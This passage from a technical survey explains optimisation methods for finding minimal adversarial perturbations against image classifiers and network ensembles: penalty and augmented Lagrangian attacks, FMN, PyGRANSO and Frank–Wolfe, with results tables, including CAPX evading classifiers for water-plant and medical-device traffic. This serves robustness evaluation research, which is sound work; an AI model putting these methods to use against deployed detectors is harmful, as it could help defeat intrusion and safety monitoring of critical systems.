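for some weight ρ > 0. Each violated constraint adds to the objective, and the others add nothing. Pixel bounds don't need a penalty, because clipping r after each step enforces them.

### Why a finite weight stops short

Suppose there is one feature, p = 2, and the constraint is r ≥ 1. For r below 1 the method minimises ½r² + (ρ/2)(1 − r)², whose derivative is zero at

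r = ρ/(1 + ρ).

The minimizing r is 0.5 for ρ = 1, 0.9 for ρ = 9 and 0.99 for ρ = 99, but it doesn't reach the boundary r = 1 for any finite ρ. At the boundary, the penalty has slope zero and ½r² has slope 1, so reducing r slightly lowers the total.

The same happens with any number of linear members and any p between 1 and ∞. Setting the derivative to zero gives

sign(r_j)|r_j|^(p−1) = Σ_i ρ max(0, h_i(r)) a_ij for every coordinate j.

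This is the optimality condition of the joint problem with ρ max(0, h_i) in place of the multiplier λ_i. For large ρ, member i therefore falls short of its constraint by about λ_i/ρ. Increasing ρ shrinks the shortfall but makes the objective much steeper along the members' normals than in other directions. A gradient method must then take very short steps to stay stable, so it makes slow progress in directions where only the norm changes.

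Penalising the violation itself instead of its square avoids the shortfall. In the example, ½r² + ρ max(0, 1 − r) has its minimum at exactly r = 1 when ρ is at least 1, the value of the multiplier. But the objective has a kink at the solution, where gradient methods tend to jump back and forth. PyGRANSO, a general constrained solver, uses an exact penalty of this kind with an algorithm designed to handle kinks.

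### Searching for one weight

The first attack on deep networks was a penalty method. According to *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021), Szegedy and co-authors minimised the norm of the perturbation plus a weight times a loss that falls as the network's prediction moves towards a chosen wrong class. They kept the pixels within their bounds and used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients. They then used a line search over the weight to look for the smallest perturbation that worked. Each new weight required a complete optimisation, which made the attack impractical for large networks.

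Carlini and Wagner kept this structure but compared different losses, optimisers and ways of handling the pixel bounds. Their attack uses a hinge loss on the scores, so once the wrong class leads by enough, changing the image further doesn't lower the loss. A binary search lowers the weight on this loss after a success and raises it after a failure. Matyasko and Chau ran the attack with nine weights and up to 10,000 iterations for each.

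For a single linear classifier, searching for the penalty weight is effectively searching for the multiplier, since a hinge penalty works if and only if its weight is at least as large as the multiplier. No single starting value suits every case. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude between images and between models.

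### One weight for several members

An ensemble has one multiplier for each member, and the multipliers can be very different. In the two-feature example from the beginning, the constraints are r_1 ≥ 3 and r_2 ≥ 1. The solution is (3, 1) for every p, and the multipliers are 3^(p−1) and 1. The table shows how large the weight of a quadratic penalty must be to bring each member within 0.01 of its boundary.

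| p | Multipliers | Weight for member 1 | Weight for member 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.73 and 1 | 173 | 99 |
| 2 | 3 and 1 | 299 | 99 |
| 8 | 2,187 and 1 | 214,000 | 93 |

At p = 8, the first member needs a weight over 2,000 times larger than the second does, so a weight that suits the second leaves the first far from its boundary. Minimising ‖r‖8 instead of its eighth power doesn't remove this imbalance, because it scales both multipliers by the same factor. The scale of the scores also matters, since multiplying a member's scores by 10 makes its quadratic penalty 100 times as large.

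Separate weights would solve this, but searching for them takes too long. Trying nine values for each of five members means 59,049 optimisations.

### Deriving the multiplier update

The augmented Lagrangian method computes the multipliers as it goes. To derive it, write each constraint as an equation, h_i(r) + s_i = 0, where the slack s_i ≥ 0 is the amount by which member i has passed its boundary. Then add both a multiplier term and a quadratic penalty to the objective:

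‖r‖p^p/p + Σ_i [λ_i (h_i(r) + s_i) + (ρ_i/2)(h_i(r) + s_i)²].

For fixed r, each s_i appears in only one bracket. The bracket's derivative with respect to s_i is zero at s_i = −λ_i/ρ_i − h_i(r), and if that value is negative, the best choice is s_i = 0. Substituting this back removes the slacks and leaves

‖r‖p^p/p + Σ_i [max(0, λ_i + ρ_i h_i(r))² − λ_i²]/(2ρ_i).

With every λ_i = 0, this is the quadratic penalty again. In general, its gradient with respect to r contains ∇h_i multiplied by max(0, λ_i + ρ_i h_i(r)), which is where the optimality conditions have the multiplier. So after minimising over r, the method makes that number the new multiplier:

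λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + ρ_i h_i(r)).

A member that still answers correctly gets a larger multiplier, and one that is past its boundary gets a smaller one, down to zero.

In the one-feature example with ρ = 9, the first minimisation gives r = 0.9, just as the penalty method does. The multiplier then becomes 0.9, the next minimisation gives r = 0.99, and the one after that gives 0.999. The error shrinks tenfold each time although ρ stays the same.

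Using a separate ρ_i for each constraint also helps when p is large. To reduce the error in the multipliers tenfold per round near the solution, the two-member example at p = 8 needs ρ_1 ≈ 46,000 but only ρ_2 ≈ 63.

If all members are linear and each minimisation is accurate, the method converges to the smallest perturbation for any fixed positive ρ_i. For networks, the standard theory applies only near a well-behaved local minimum and requires ρ to exceed a threshold.

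The last section's example with contradictory linearised constraints shows why. The first member errs when r ≥ 1 and the second when (r − 0.5)² ≥ 4, so the smallest valid perturbation is 2.5, with multipliers 0 and 0.625. Without the quadratic term, the function to minimise would be ½r² + 0.625(4 − (r − 0.5)²). Its second derivative is −0.25, so r = 2.5 is a maximum. The quadratic term adds 16ρ to the second derivative there, so r = 2.5 becomes a local minimum when ρ > 1/64.

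Even then, the search has to reach the right region. A quadratic penalty method with a large weight, moving downhill from r = 0, goes left because that reduces the second member's larger shortfall. It ends near r = −1.33, where neither member errs and a small move in either direction increases the total penalty.

### ALMA: updating the multiplier at every step

Rony and colleagues based ALMA, an attack on a single network, on this method. They found the textbook version too slow because it nearly completes a minimisation before each multiplier update. ALMA instead takes one gradient step on r and makes one multiplier update per iteration, and it runs for a fixed 100 or 1,000 iterations.

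They measure the shortfall as the correct class's lead divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect this ratio. They also replace the quadratic penalty with a function whose derivative gives a more aggressive update:

new multiplier = λ + 2λρh + ½ρ²h² if h ≥ 0, and λ/(1 − ρh)² if h < 0.

For λ = ρ = 1 and h = 0.5, this raises the multiplier to 2.125, whereas the standard update raises it to 1.5.

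Updating the multiplier after every step can make it spike, so that the penalty dominates and pushes r much further than necessary. ALMA therefore averages the old multiplier with the new one, with a weight of 0.9 on the old one in runs of 1,000 steps and 0.5 in runs of 100. On one MNIST image, this averaging reduced the final ℓ2 size from 2.13 to 1.71. The attack also multiplies ρ by 1.2 every ten steps if it hasn't found an adversarial example yet and the shortfall has dropped by less than 5%. After the first success, it gradually reduces the step size to a hundredth of its initial value.

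On three CIFAR-10 networks, ALMA reached a median ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.40 in 100 steps, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed about 8,000 gradient evaluations to reach the same median.

ALMA only needs the gradient of the distance, so Rony and colleagues could also use it with the ℓ1 norm and two measures of how different images look to people. For p = 1.5 or p = 8, one would replace the distance function and choose a new initial step size. At p = 8, ‖r‖₈ is a better distance than its eighth power. A pixel change of 0.03 adds only about 7 × 10⁻¹³ to the eighth power, so the distance term would have almost no influence until the multiplier became similarly small.

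For an ensemble, each member would need its own shortfall, multiplier λ_i and penalty parameter ρ_i. The usual convergence proofs don't carry over to ALMA, because they assume that the objective is minimised accurately between multiplier updates. The attack returns the smallest adversarial perturbation it encountered, whose norm is an upper bound on the minimum.

### CAPX: many inputs and many rules

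*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* applies the augmented Lagrangian to a problem with many constraints. Its CAPX algorithm searches for one perturbation that makes a two-class network misclassify n inputs of the same class, while each perturbed input satisfies q rules about its features. This gives n(q + 1) constraints, each with its own multiplier and penalty weight.

In each iteration, the algorithm takes one gradient step on r and then applies the standard update to every multiplier. At regular intervals, it also multiplies the penalty weight of each violated constraint by a fixed factor, up to a cap such as 10⁴. All these updates can run in parallel. The older methods in the comparison process inputs one at a time, and their steps for different inputs often conflict. UAP, which repeatedly applies DeepFool, ignores the feature rules, and ConAML can enforce only linear ones.

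The experiments used loan data, general network traffic, medical device traffic, and sensor readings from a water treatment plant and a water distribution system. For the two water systems, the method derived the rule from the data by finding a direction along which normal readings stay close to zero. It then required perturbed readings to stay close to zero along that direction too.

The table gives the share of 3,000 unseen inputs that the perturbation changed successfully without breaking a rule, and the time taken to compute the perturbation. The ℓ2 budget was at most 0.4.

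| Data | CAPX | ConAML | UAP | CAPX time | ConAML time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 2.9% | 0% | 0% | 18.5 s | 843 s |
| Network traffic | 58.3% | 10.3% | 4.4% | 7.3 s | 415 s |
| Medical devices | 75.4% | 35.1% | 0% | 3.6 s | 416 s |
| Water treatment | 49.6% | 10.7% | 0% | 2.6 s | 458 s |
| Water distribution | 12.2% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.3 s | 415 s |

CAPx, a version for single inputs, has only q + 1 constraints. With 300 iterations, it beat the evolutionary search MoEvA2 on all five datasets, for example by 45.2% to 19.4% on loans. When both ran for 625 iterations and MoEvA2's population was made ten times as large, MoEvA2 reached 69.4% on loans and CAPx reached 56.6%, so CAPx must miss valid perturbations for some loan applications. MoEvA2 took about six times as long per iteration as CAPx on loans and over 70 times as long on the other datasets.

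Although the objective contains the squared ℓ2 norm, CAPX returns the iterate with the highest success rate on the training inputs, not the smallest one that works. The results therefore don't show how close its perturbation is to minimal. To solve the joint problem for an ensemble, one would replace the n inputs with the ensemble's m members and keep the smallest r that fools them all.

According to the paper, the formulation extends to every p ≥ 1. For p = 1.5 or p = 8, the gradient of the norm term changes from r_j to sign(r_j)|r_j|^(p−1), and enforcing a budget requires projecting onto a different ball. CAPX and ALMA both take only one gradient step between multiplier updates, so the standard guarantees don't apply to them.

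### A proximal step for the norm

Gradient steps work poorly when the norm has kinks, as at p = 1 and p = ∞. Matyasko and Chau handle the norm separately in an attack they describe as a two-player game. One player chooses the perturbation r to minimise a weighted sum of the norm and a smooth loss. The other shifts weight towards the loss while the network still classifies the input correctly, and back towards the norm once the network misclassifies it. Both players move in every iteration, so the attack needs no outer search over weights.

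The first player takes a gradient step on the loss alone, which gives a point v. It then moves to the point u that minimises

κ‖u‖p + ½‖u − v‖2²,

where κ is the step size times the current weight of the norm relative to the loss. This is the proximal step, which reduces the norm without moving far from v. For convex problems with a kinked norm, the error after T proximal gradient steps is of order 1/T, compared with 1/√T for ordinary subgradient steps.

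The proximal step has an explicit form for a few norms. The last column shows the result for v = (3, −4) with κ = 1.

| Norm | Proximal step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Move every entry towards zero by κ, stopping at zero | (2, −3) |
| ℓ2 | Shorten the vector by κ, stopping at zero | (2.4, −3.2) |
| ℓ∞ | Subtract the nearest point to v in the ℓ1 ball of radius κ | (3, −3) |

Matyasko and Chau also minimise the number of changed entries. In that case, the step sets every entry with absolute value below √(2κ) to zero. For a general norm, the step subtracts the nearest point in the dual-norm ball. Their general formula mistakenly uses the ball of the original norm, but their ℓ∞ formula is correct.

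At p = 1.5 the dual ball is the ℓ3 ball and at p = 8 it is the ℓ8/7 ball, and finding the nearest point in either takes a numerical search. It is simpler to put ‖u‖p^p/p in the objective in place of the norm, because the problem then splits into one equation per coordinate:

|u_j| + κ|u_j|^(p−1) = |v_j|.

At p = 1.5 this is a quadratic equation in √|u_j|, so it still has a closed-form solution, and the same v gives (1.70, −2.44). At p = 8 the equation has degree seven and generally no solution in radicals, but a few Newton steps for each pixel give (1.10, −1.16). For both values of p the norm is differentiable except at r = 0, so one could also use Matyasko and Chau's simpler version, which takes gradient steps on the whole objective.

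For m networks, the second player would need a weight for each network's loss and would increase the weight for each network that still classifies the input correctly. The theory gives only a weak form of equilibrium, because the first player uses a smooth loss while the second uses the network's actual classifications. This equilibrium describes the players' choices over many rounds, so it doesn't show that the best perturbation found is the smallest possible.

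### Adjusting the norm bound instead

Some attacks avoid a penalty weight by putting the norm in the constraint and the shortfall in the objective, then adjusting the size limit ε. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier attack of this type, DDN, which works only for ℓ2. DDN takes a gradient step and rescales the perturbation to length exactly ε. It then reduces ε if the result is adversarial and increases it otherwise.

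Their own attack, FMN, supports p = 1, 2 and ∞, as well as a limit on the number of changed entries. Each iteration first updates ε:

- If the network still answers correctly and FMN has found no adversarial example yet, ε ← ‖r‖p + h(r)/‖∇h(r)‖q.
- If the network answers correctly but FMN found an adversarial example earlier, ε ← (1 + γ)ε.
- If the network errs, ε becomes the smaller of (1 − γ)ε and the size of the best perturbation so far.

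The first rule adds the single-constraint distance to the linearised boundary. FMN then updates the perturbation by

r ← r − α∇h(r)/‖∇h(r)‖2,

projects it onto the ℓp ball of radius ε and clips the pixels. The step sizes α and γ decrease over the run. With a constant γ of 0.05, ε would continue to jump by about 5% around the boundary.

DDN rescales the perturbation to size ε at every step, while FMN projects it back to that size only if it is larger. Pintor and colleagues explain that constant rescaling hinders the search for sparse perturbations. The projection clips each entry for ℓ∞ and rescales the vector for ℓ2. For ℓ1, it needs a slightly longer algorithm, which is still exact.

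For p = 1.5 or p = 8, the point u in the ball nearest to v satisfies the coordinate equation from the proximal step, with κ chosen so that ‖u‖p = ε. Bisection finds κ. Each trial value requires evaluating one formula per pixel at p = 1.5 and a few Newton steps per pixel at p = 8. Rescaling v to size ε is faster and also satisfies the limit, but for these norms it generally doesn't give the nearest point.

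FMN can handle an ensemble without weighting its members if h(r) is the largest shortfall among them. The gradient then comes only from the member with that shortfall. Near a solution with several active constraints, that member can change at every step, so the search may zigzag.

The results of FMN depend on the loss and the step sizes. HO-FMN, introduced by Floris, Mura and colleagues in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, automated these choices for ℓ∞ attacks on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks. In the tuning runs at a budget of 8/255, mean robust accuracy was 64–68% when the loss was the difference between scores and 83–96% when it was cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Using cross-entropy would therefore have made the networks look much more robust than they were.

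*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2025) tunes FMN's settings with Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts the median perturbation size for untried settings, and the search tests the most promising ones. The paper also replaces FMN's normalised gradient with the direction of unit ℓp norm that changes the loss fastest to first order. Its formulation covers p = 1, 2 and ∞, but the single-constraint formula gives this direction for every p. Only the projection would need a new routine at p = 1.5 or p = 8.

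Even with tuning, these attacks aren't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Pintor and colleagues expect FMN to approach a local optimum if it runs long enough with small enough final steps, but a different starting point may lead to a smaller perturbation.

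## What do general constrained solvers add when p is not 1, 2 or ∞?

Most software for attacking networks offers only p = 1, 2 and ∞, usually because the attacks rely on projection onto the ℓp ball. Projected gradient descent takes a gradient step on the loss and then projects the perturbation, moving it to the nearest point of the ball of radius ε. APGD, the version in the widely used AutoAttack package, adds automatic step sizes and momentum but still projects in every iteration. The projection is easy to compute exactly for the three standard norms, but generally has no formula for other values of p. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, and Liang and colleagues both give this as the reason APGD doesn't cover those values.

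### Computing the projection numerically

Let v be the perturbation after the gradient step and u the nearest point with ‖u‖p ≤ ε. If v is outside the ball, each coordinate satisfies the equation from the last section,

|u_j| + κ|u_j|^(p−1) = |v_j|,

where κ takes the value that makes ‖u‖p equal to ε. Won, Lange and Xu (2022), in *A unified analysis of convex and non-convex ℓp-ball projection problems*, solve this with one Newton's method inside another. The inner one finds every |u_j| for the current κ, and the outer one adjusts κ. The outer method is reliable because it maximises a smooth concave function of one variable. For p < 2 an inner step can overshoot to a negative number, so they solve an equivalent equation that contains the dual exponent q, which is then greater than 2.

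For example, the nearest point to (3, 4) in the ℓ8 ball of radius 3 is about (2.54, 2.89). Rescaling (3, 4) to the same ℓ8 norm gives (2.22, 2.96), which is farther away.

Won and colleagues timed the projection of random vectors with a million coordinates on one processor core. They compared their method with bisection on κ and with an older projected Newton method.

| p | Nested Newton | Bisection | Projected Newton |
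|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.1 s | 31.6 s | 1.9 s |
| 4 | 6.7 s | 42.3 s | 2.5 s |
| 10 | 13.4 s | 284.9 s | 3.9 s |

The projected Newton method was less accurate. At p = 1.5, its errors in the optimality conditions added up to 0.036 over the million coordinates, compared with 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for the nested method. The difference would probably not affect an attack, since its gradient steps are only approximate. If the time is proportional to the number of coordinates, the nested method needs about 0.025 seconds for a 32 × 32 colour image at p = 1.5, or 2.5 seconds for an attack with 100 steps.

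Pixel bounds add little work. For a given κ, each coordinate is a separate convex problem, so clipping u_j to its permitted range solves it exactly, and only the search for κ changes. APGD instead projects onto the bounds and the ball one after the other. Liang and colleagues show that at p = 2 this gives a point that satisfies both constraints, but generally not the nearest one.

A projected gradient attack is therefore possible for every p > 1. Combettes and Pokutta (2021), in *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets*, knew of no projection method designed for these ℓp balls, but Won and colleagues compare their own method with one from 2010. The restriction to three norms seems to be more for convenience than because of any real obstacle.

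### Sequential quadratic programming

A general constrained solver avoids the projection by treating the norm as one more function. For a network ensemble, the problem is to minimise f(r) subject to h_i(r) ≤ 0 for every member, where f is the norm or a power of it and h_i is member i's shortfall. Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) finds each step s by solving

minimise ∇f(r)·s + ½ sᵀHs subject to h_i(r) + ∇h_i(r)·s ≤ 0 for every i.

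The constraints are the same as in repeated linearisation. The difference is the matrix H, which approximates the second derivatives of the Lagrangian f + Σλ_i h_i, with the multipliers λ_i taken from the previous subproblem. H therefore includes the curvature of the members' boundaries as well as that of the norm.

This curvature stops the cycling in the earlier example, where a network errs when r_2 ≥ 1 + r_1² and the smallest ℓ2 perturbation is (0, 1). With f = ½‖r‖², repeated linearisation moved r_1 from 0.1 to −0.19, and r_1 then oscillated. The multiplier at the solution is 1, so the Lagrangian's second derivatives are 3 and 1, whereas those of f are both 1. With the Lagrangian's second derivatives in H, one SQP step from r_1 = 0.1 moves r_1 to 0.0007.

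Far from the solution, a full step can lead to a worse point. A line search therefore starts with the full step and shortens it until a penalty function, which combines f with the constraint violations, has decreased enough.

### Why smooth solvers fit networks badly

IPOPT and the similar solver Knitro assume that the objective and all constraints have continuous derivatives. Liang and colleagues point out that attacks on networks break this assumption because a ReLU unit has a kink at zero, the highest-scoring wrong class can change from one point to the next, and the ℓ∞ norm has the kinks described earlier. These solvers also rely on the user to supply gradients. Automatic differentiation can compute them, but it doesn't remove the kinks.

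In a ReLU network, the second derivatives of the scores are zero wherever they exist, so the boundary bends only at its kinks. A solver that computes exact second derivatives would capture none of this bending.

PyGRANSO requires only that the functions be differentiable almost everywhere. It builds H with the BFGS formula, which estimates curvature from the change in gradient between successive points, so a kink between two points appears as strong curvature. Its subproblem is

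minimise ν∇f(r)·s + Σt_i + ½ sᵀHs subject to h_i(r) + ∇h_i(r)·s ≤ t_i and t_i ≥ 0.

The variables t_i allow violations but penalise them, so the subproblem has a solution even when the linearised constraints cannot all be satisfied. The weight ν > 0 determines how much the norm matters relative to the violations. If a step would remove too little of the violation, the solver computes a second step that ignores the norm. It then reduces ν until the step that includes the norm removes a fixed fraction of the violation that the second step would remove.

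The usual rule of stopping when the gradient is small also needs replacing, because gradients don't shrink near a kink. For example, |r| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at its minimum. PyGRANSO therefore collects gradients from recent points and finds the combination that gives the shortest step. For |r|, the slopes 1 and −1 average to zero, which identifies the minimum. The solver stops when this shortest step and the total constraint violation are both below user-set tolerances, which are 10⁻² in most of Liang and colleagues' experiments.

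By contrast, APGD and FAB stop after a fixed number of iterations. When Liang and colleagues raised the limit from the default 100 iterations to 500 or 1,000, both attacks often found their best result well after iteration 100. Users can check whether a PyGRANSO run has finished by using its tests, but passing them doesn't prove that the perturbation is the smallest, even locally.

The stationarity test is also less strict at large p. In the two-feature example with constraints r_1 ≥ 3 and r_2 ≥ 1, the ℓ8 solution is (3, 1). At (3, 1.5), the derivative of the norm with respect to r_2 is 0.008, so with H equal to the identity this point would pass the test at a tolerance of 10⁻². Its ℓ8 norm is within 0.05% of the minimum, but its second coordinate is 50% too large.

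### Folding thousands of constraints into a few

The pixel bounds of a 32 × 32 colour image add 6,144 constraints, and every subproblem would have to handle all of them. Liang and colleagues reduce the number by constraint folding. They replace each constraint c_k(r) ≤ 0 by its violation max(c_k(r), 0) and require the Euclidean norm of the list of violations to be at most zero:

‖(max(c_1(r), 0), max(c_2(r), 0), …)‖2 ≤ 0.

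A norm is zero only if every entry is zero, so folding doesn't change which perturbations are permitted. The new constraint has a kink along the edge of the permitted set, which would be a problem for IPOPT but not for PyGRANSO. For one network with p = 1.5 or p = 8, this leaves two constraints, the shortfall and the folded pixel bounds.

At p = ∞ they minimise the auxiliary variable τ from the linear programme and fold the conditions |r_j| ≤ τ into a single constraint. Without this reformulation, the solver may change only a few pixels in each iteration. They also multiply the objective by √d, which is about 55 for a small colour image. Otherwise the objective is on the order of 0.01 and constraint violations can outweigh it, since the solver can reduce the objective's weight but never increase it. At p = 1 they give each coordinate its own τ_j and minimise the sum. This gave smaller perturbations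 than minimising the ℓ1 norm directly on all but one of 18 CIFAR-10 images.

After folding, the tolerance applies to the combined violation rather than to each coordinate. If the folded violation is at most 0.01, one coordinate can exceed its limit by 0.01, or all 3,072 can exceed theirs by 0.00018. An excess of 0.01 in one coordinate matters at p = ∞, where typical minimal sizes are around 0.03. Measuring ‖r‖∞ on the final perturbation, instead of reading the size from τ, avoids this problem.

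### Choosing a starting point

Liang and colleagues run the solver in two stages. For the min-radius form on CIFAR-10, they start from ten random points and run 50 iterations from each. They keep the start that led to the smallest perturbation meeting the constraints. If no start led to one, they keep the start with the least violation. The second stage continues from that start for up to 4,000 iterations.

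The earlier example with contradictory linearised constraints shows why the start matters. One member errs when r ≥ 1 and the other when (r − 0.5)² ≥ 4, so the smallest valid perturbation is 2.5. At r = 0 the slopes of the two violations cancel, so the solver stops there, with a total violation of 4.75. It can end near −1.5, where the first member still answers correctly, if it starts slightly to the left of 0, while moving downhill from slightly to the right leads to 2.5 if ν is small enough. The feasibility test rejects the result in the first two cases, and the first stage would discard those starts.

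### Results at p = 1.5 and p = 8

Liang and colleagues had no other attack to use as a baseline for these norms, so they used two consistency checks. The first was whether the minimal perturbation sizes were ordered correctly across norms, and they were on all 60 CIFAR-10 images, as reported earlier. This check is weak because a solver could return perturbations 20% too large for every p and still pass.

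For the second check, they ran the max-loss form on each image with budgets of 0.8 and 1.2 times the perturbation size found for that image. If those sizes were minimal and the max-loss solver were perfect, the network would classify every image correctly at the smaller budget and none correctly at the larger.

| Norm | Accuracy at 0.8 times the size | Accuracy at 1.2 times the size |
|---|---|---|
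| ℓ1.5 | 98.33% | 13% |
| ℓ8 | 93.33% | 1% |

The left column suggests that one of the 60 images at p = 1.5, and four at p = 8, had an adversarial perturbation at least 20% smaller than the one from the min-radius run. In the right column, every image already had a known successful perturbation within the budget, so the 13% are failures of the max-loss solver. This makes the left column weaker evidence, since the same solver may have missed smaller perturbations there.

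An earlier paper, *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022), reported 100% success against a robust ImageNet network with budgets of 444 at p = 1.5 and 0.70 at p = 8. The paper does not claim that these budgets are reasonable. Each is large enough to change every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by about 40 of the 255 brightness levels. Success at such budgets shows that the solver runs for these norms but gives little evidence of how well it minimises.

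The standard norms allow a direct comparison with FAB. The table gives the mean size of the smallest perturbations found on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Images | Norm | FAB | PyGRANSO with folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 13.92 | 12.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.0298 | 0.0298 |
| ImageNet subset | ℓ1 | 435.4 | 408.1 |
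| ImageNet subset | ℓ2 | 6.75 | 6.71 |
| ImageNet subset | ℓ∞ | 0.028 | 0.029 |

The two methods have similar mean ℓ2 perturbation sizes on CIFAR-10, but the differences between them on individual images have a standard deviation of 0.25, a quarter of the typical perturbation size. Running both methods and keeping the smaller perturbation would therefore improve on either alone.

On an A100 GPU, PyGRANSO with folding was on average faster than FAB in the min-radius form, except for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. FAB ran with AutoAttack's default of five restarts and 100 iterations each. In the max-loss form, PyGRANSO took up to about ten times as long as APGD. Liang and colleagues consider PyGRANSO suitable for evaluating robustness, but perhaps too slow for adversarial training.

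### Adding the members of an ensemble

Liang and colleagues attack one network at a time. To attack m networks, one can give PyGRANSO m separate shortfall constraints or fold them into one, but folding loses information that the solver could use. Take p = 2 and two linear networks with normals (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and gaps of 3 and 1. The smallest perturbation that satisfies both constraints is (3, 0). With separate constraints, f = ½‖r‖2² and H equal to the identity, the solver starts at r = 0 and reaches this answer in a single subproblem that enforces the linearised constraints. After folding, the constraint's gradient is a sum of the networks' gradients weighted by their shortfalls. The subproblem then contains only the combined condition (3.6, 0.8)·r ≥ 10, and the solver moves to (2.65, 0.59), where the first network is still 0.35 short of its boundary.

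The multipliers also become harder to interpret. With separate constraints, the subproblem's dual has one variable between 0 and 1 for each member, and dividing it by ν gives an estimate of λ_i. A folded group has only one multiplier, and any value of at least

√(λ_1² + … + λ_m²)

satisfies the optimality conditions. In the two-feature example with f = ½‖r‖2², the multipliers are 3 and 1, so every number from √10 upwards is a valid multiplier for the folded constraint. It no longer shows which member shaped the solution.

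One can recover the λ_i afterwards by solving a small least-squares problem for the non-negative values that bring Σλ_i∇h_i closest to −∇f, using only the active members and the pixels that are not at their limits. It is simpler, however, to fold the pixel bounds into one constraint and keep a separate constraint for each member. Five networks then give six constraints, which the solver can easily handle.

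### Frank–Wolfe: a linear step instead of a projection

The Frank–Wolfe algorithm works in the max-loss form and never projects. In each iteration it finds the point z in the ball that maximises the linearised loss, w·z, where w is the gradient of the loss. It then moves part of the way there:

r ← (1 − γ)r + γz, with γ between 0 and 1.

Both r and z are in the ball, which is convex, so the new r is too. For every p strictly between 1 and ∞, z has the closed form

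z_j = ε sign(w_j)|w_j|^(q−1)/‖w‖q^(q−1).

The linear step is the single-constraint solution with its length fixed at ε, and it takes one pass over the pixels. Combettes and Pokutta found it about 100 times faster than the projection at p = 1, even though a fast projection exists there. At p = 2 and p = ∞ it has no significant advantage. They caution that faster iterations don't guarantee a faster attack, since a projection method may need fewer iterations.

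Earlier Frank–Wolfe attacks ignored the pixel bounds in this step and clipped the result. Boreiko and colleagues include the bounds exactly in their Auto-Frank–Wolfe attack. The solution has the same clipped-power form as in the single-constraint problem with pixel bounds, but the multiplier λ now makes ‖z‖p equal to ε instead of a·r equal to b. In the earlier three-pixel example at p = 2, ε = 0.374 gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.2) and raises the linearised loss by 1.7, whereas clipping the unbounded solution would raise it by only 1.30.

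The weight γ is M/(2 + √k) in iteration k, and the attack adjusts M during the run. Boreiko and colleagues compared this rule with fixed and steadily decreasing weights in runs of 25, 75 and 125 iterations. The rule matched or beat the best of these alternatives without tuning.

They wanted p = 1.5 for counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for a robust classifier to assign it a chosen class. In their ImageNet examples, ℓ1 changes gave single pixels unnatural colours and ℓ2 changes spread into the background, while ℓ1.5 changes stayed mostly on the object. Eighteen machine-learning researchers judged 94 sets of images. The table gives the share of positive judgements.

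| Property | ℓ1 | ℓ1.5 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Shows meaningful features of the new class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

The advantage of ℓ1.5 over ℓ2 was statistically significant for realism and subtlety. However, the study used a budget of 50 at p = 1.5, four times the 12.5 that the paper uses to measure robustness. Minimal perturbations are much smaller, so the preference may not carry over to them.

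### Which p does the 2026 study favour?

In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) varied p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. They used an ℓ1 version of APGD at p = 1 and Auto-Frank–Wolfe for larger p, including p = 1.01. They attacked five convolutional networks and four transformers on four image datasets. For each model, dataset and p, they chose the budget that reduced accuracy to a third of its original value, so that all the attacks were about equally effective.

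They measured sparsity in two ways. The Hoyer measure of a perturbation with N entries is

(√N − ‖r‖1/‖r‖2)/(√N − 1),

which is 0 if all the entries have the same magnitude and 1 if only one is non-zero. For the vectors (3.5, −3.5), (3, −4) and (7, 0) from the beginning, it is 0, 0.03 and 1. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unevenly the total change is divided among the entries.

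Three new measures gauge smoothness. Two measure how much the perturbation changes as it is blurred more strongly or as more of its high frequencies are removed, since a smooth pattern changes little. The third measures how well the values and slopes at neighbouring pixels predict each pixel. Duhme and colleagues rescaled all five measures to the range 0 to 1 for each model and dataset, then chose the p whose lowest score was highest.

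The best p was mostly between 1.3 and 1.5. It clustered around 1.3 for convolutional networks and varied more for transformers, typically from 1.4 to 1.5. After adversarial training, the average for one transformer, Swin-T v2, rose from 1.3 to 1.7. Smoothness stopped improving at about p = 1.4, and sparsity fell fastest between 1.4 and 1.8.

Sparsity peaked near p = 1.3, whereas the single-constraint formula suggests that it should rise steadily as p approaches 1. This may be partly due to the algorithm. A Frank–Wolfe perturbation is a weighted average of its starting point and the solutions to the linear subproblems from all iterations. Near p = 1 each of these solutions concentrates on a few pixels, but if the pixels differ from one iteration to the next, the average changes many of them. The results also jump between p = 1 and p = 1.01, where the attack algorithm changes. For most models,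 the ℓ1 attack changed more pixels than Frank–Wolfe did at p = 1.01, although the paper is inconsistent about the other sparsity measures.

Values of p from 1.3 to 1.5 are therefore a good compromise between these measures with this attack. The study doesn't show that people notice such perturbations less, and it didn't test p > 2.

### From a fixed budget to the smallest perturbation

Any max-loss solver can search for the smallest perturbation by bisection on ε, between 0 and the size of a known successful perturbation. Each run uses the midpoint of the interval as its budget. If the run fails, the midpoint becomes the new lower end, and if it succeeds, the size of the perturbation it found becomes the new upper end. Seven runs shrink the interval to less than 1% of its original length. If each run uses five restarts of 75 iterations, as Boreiko and colleagues do, the seven runs take 2,625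 gradient evaluations.

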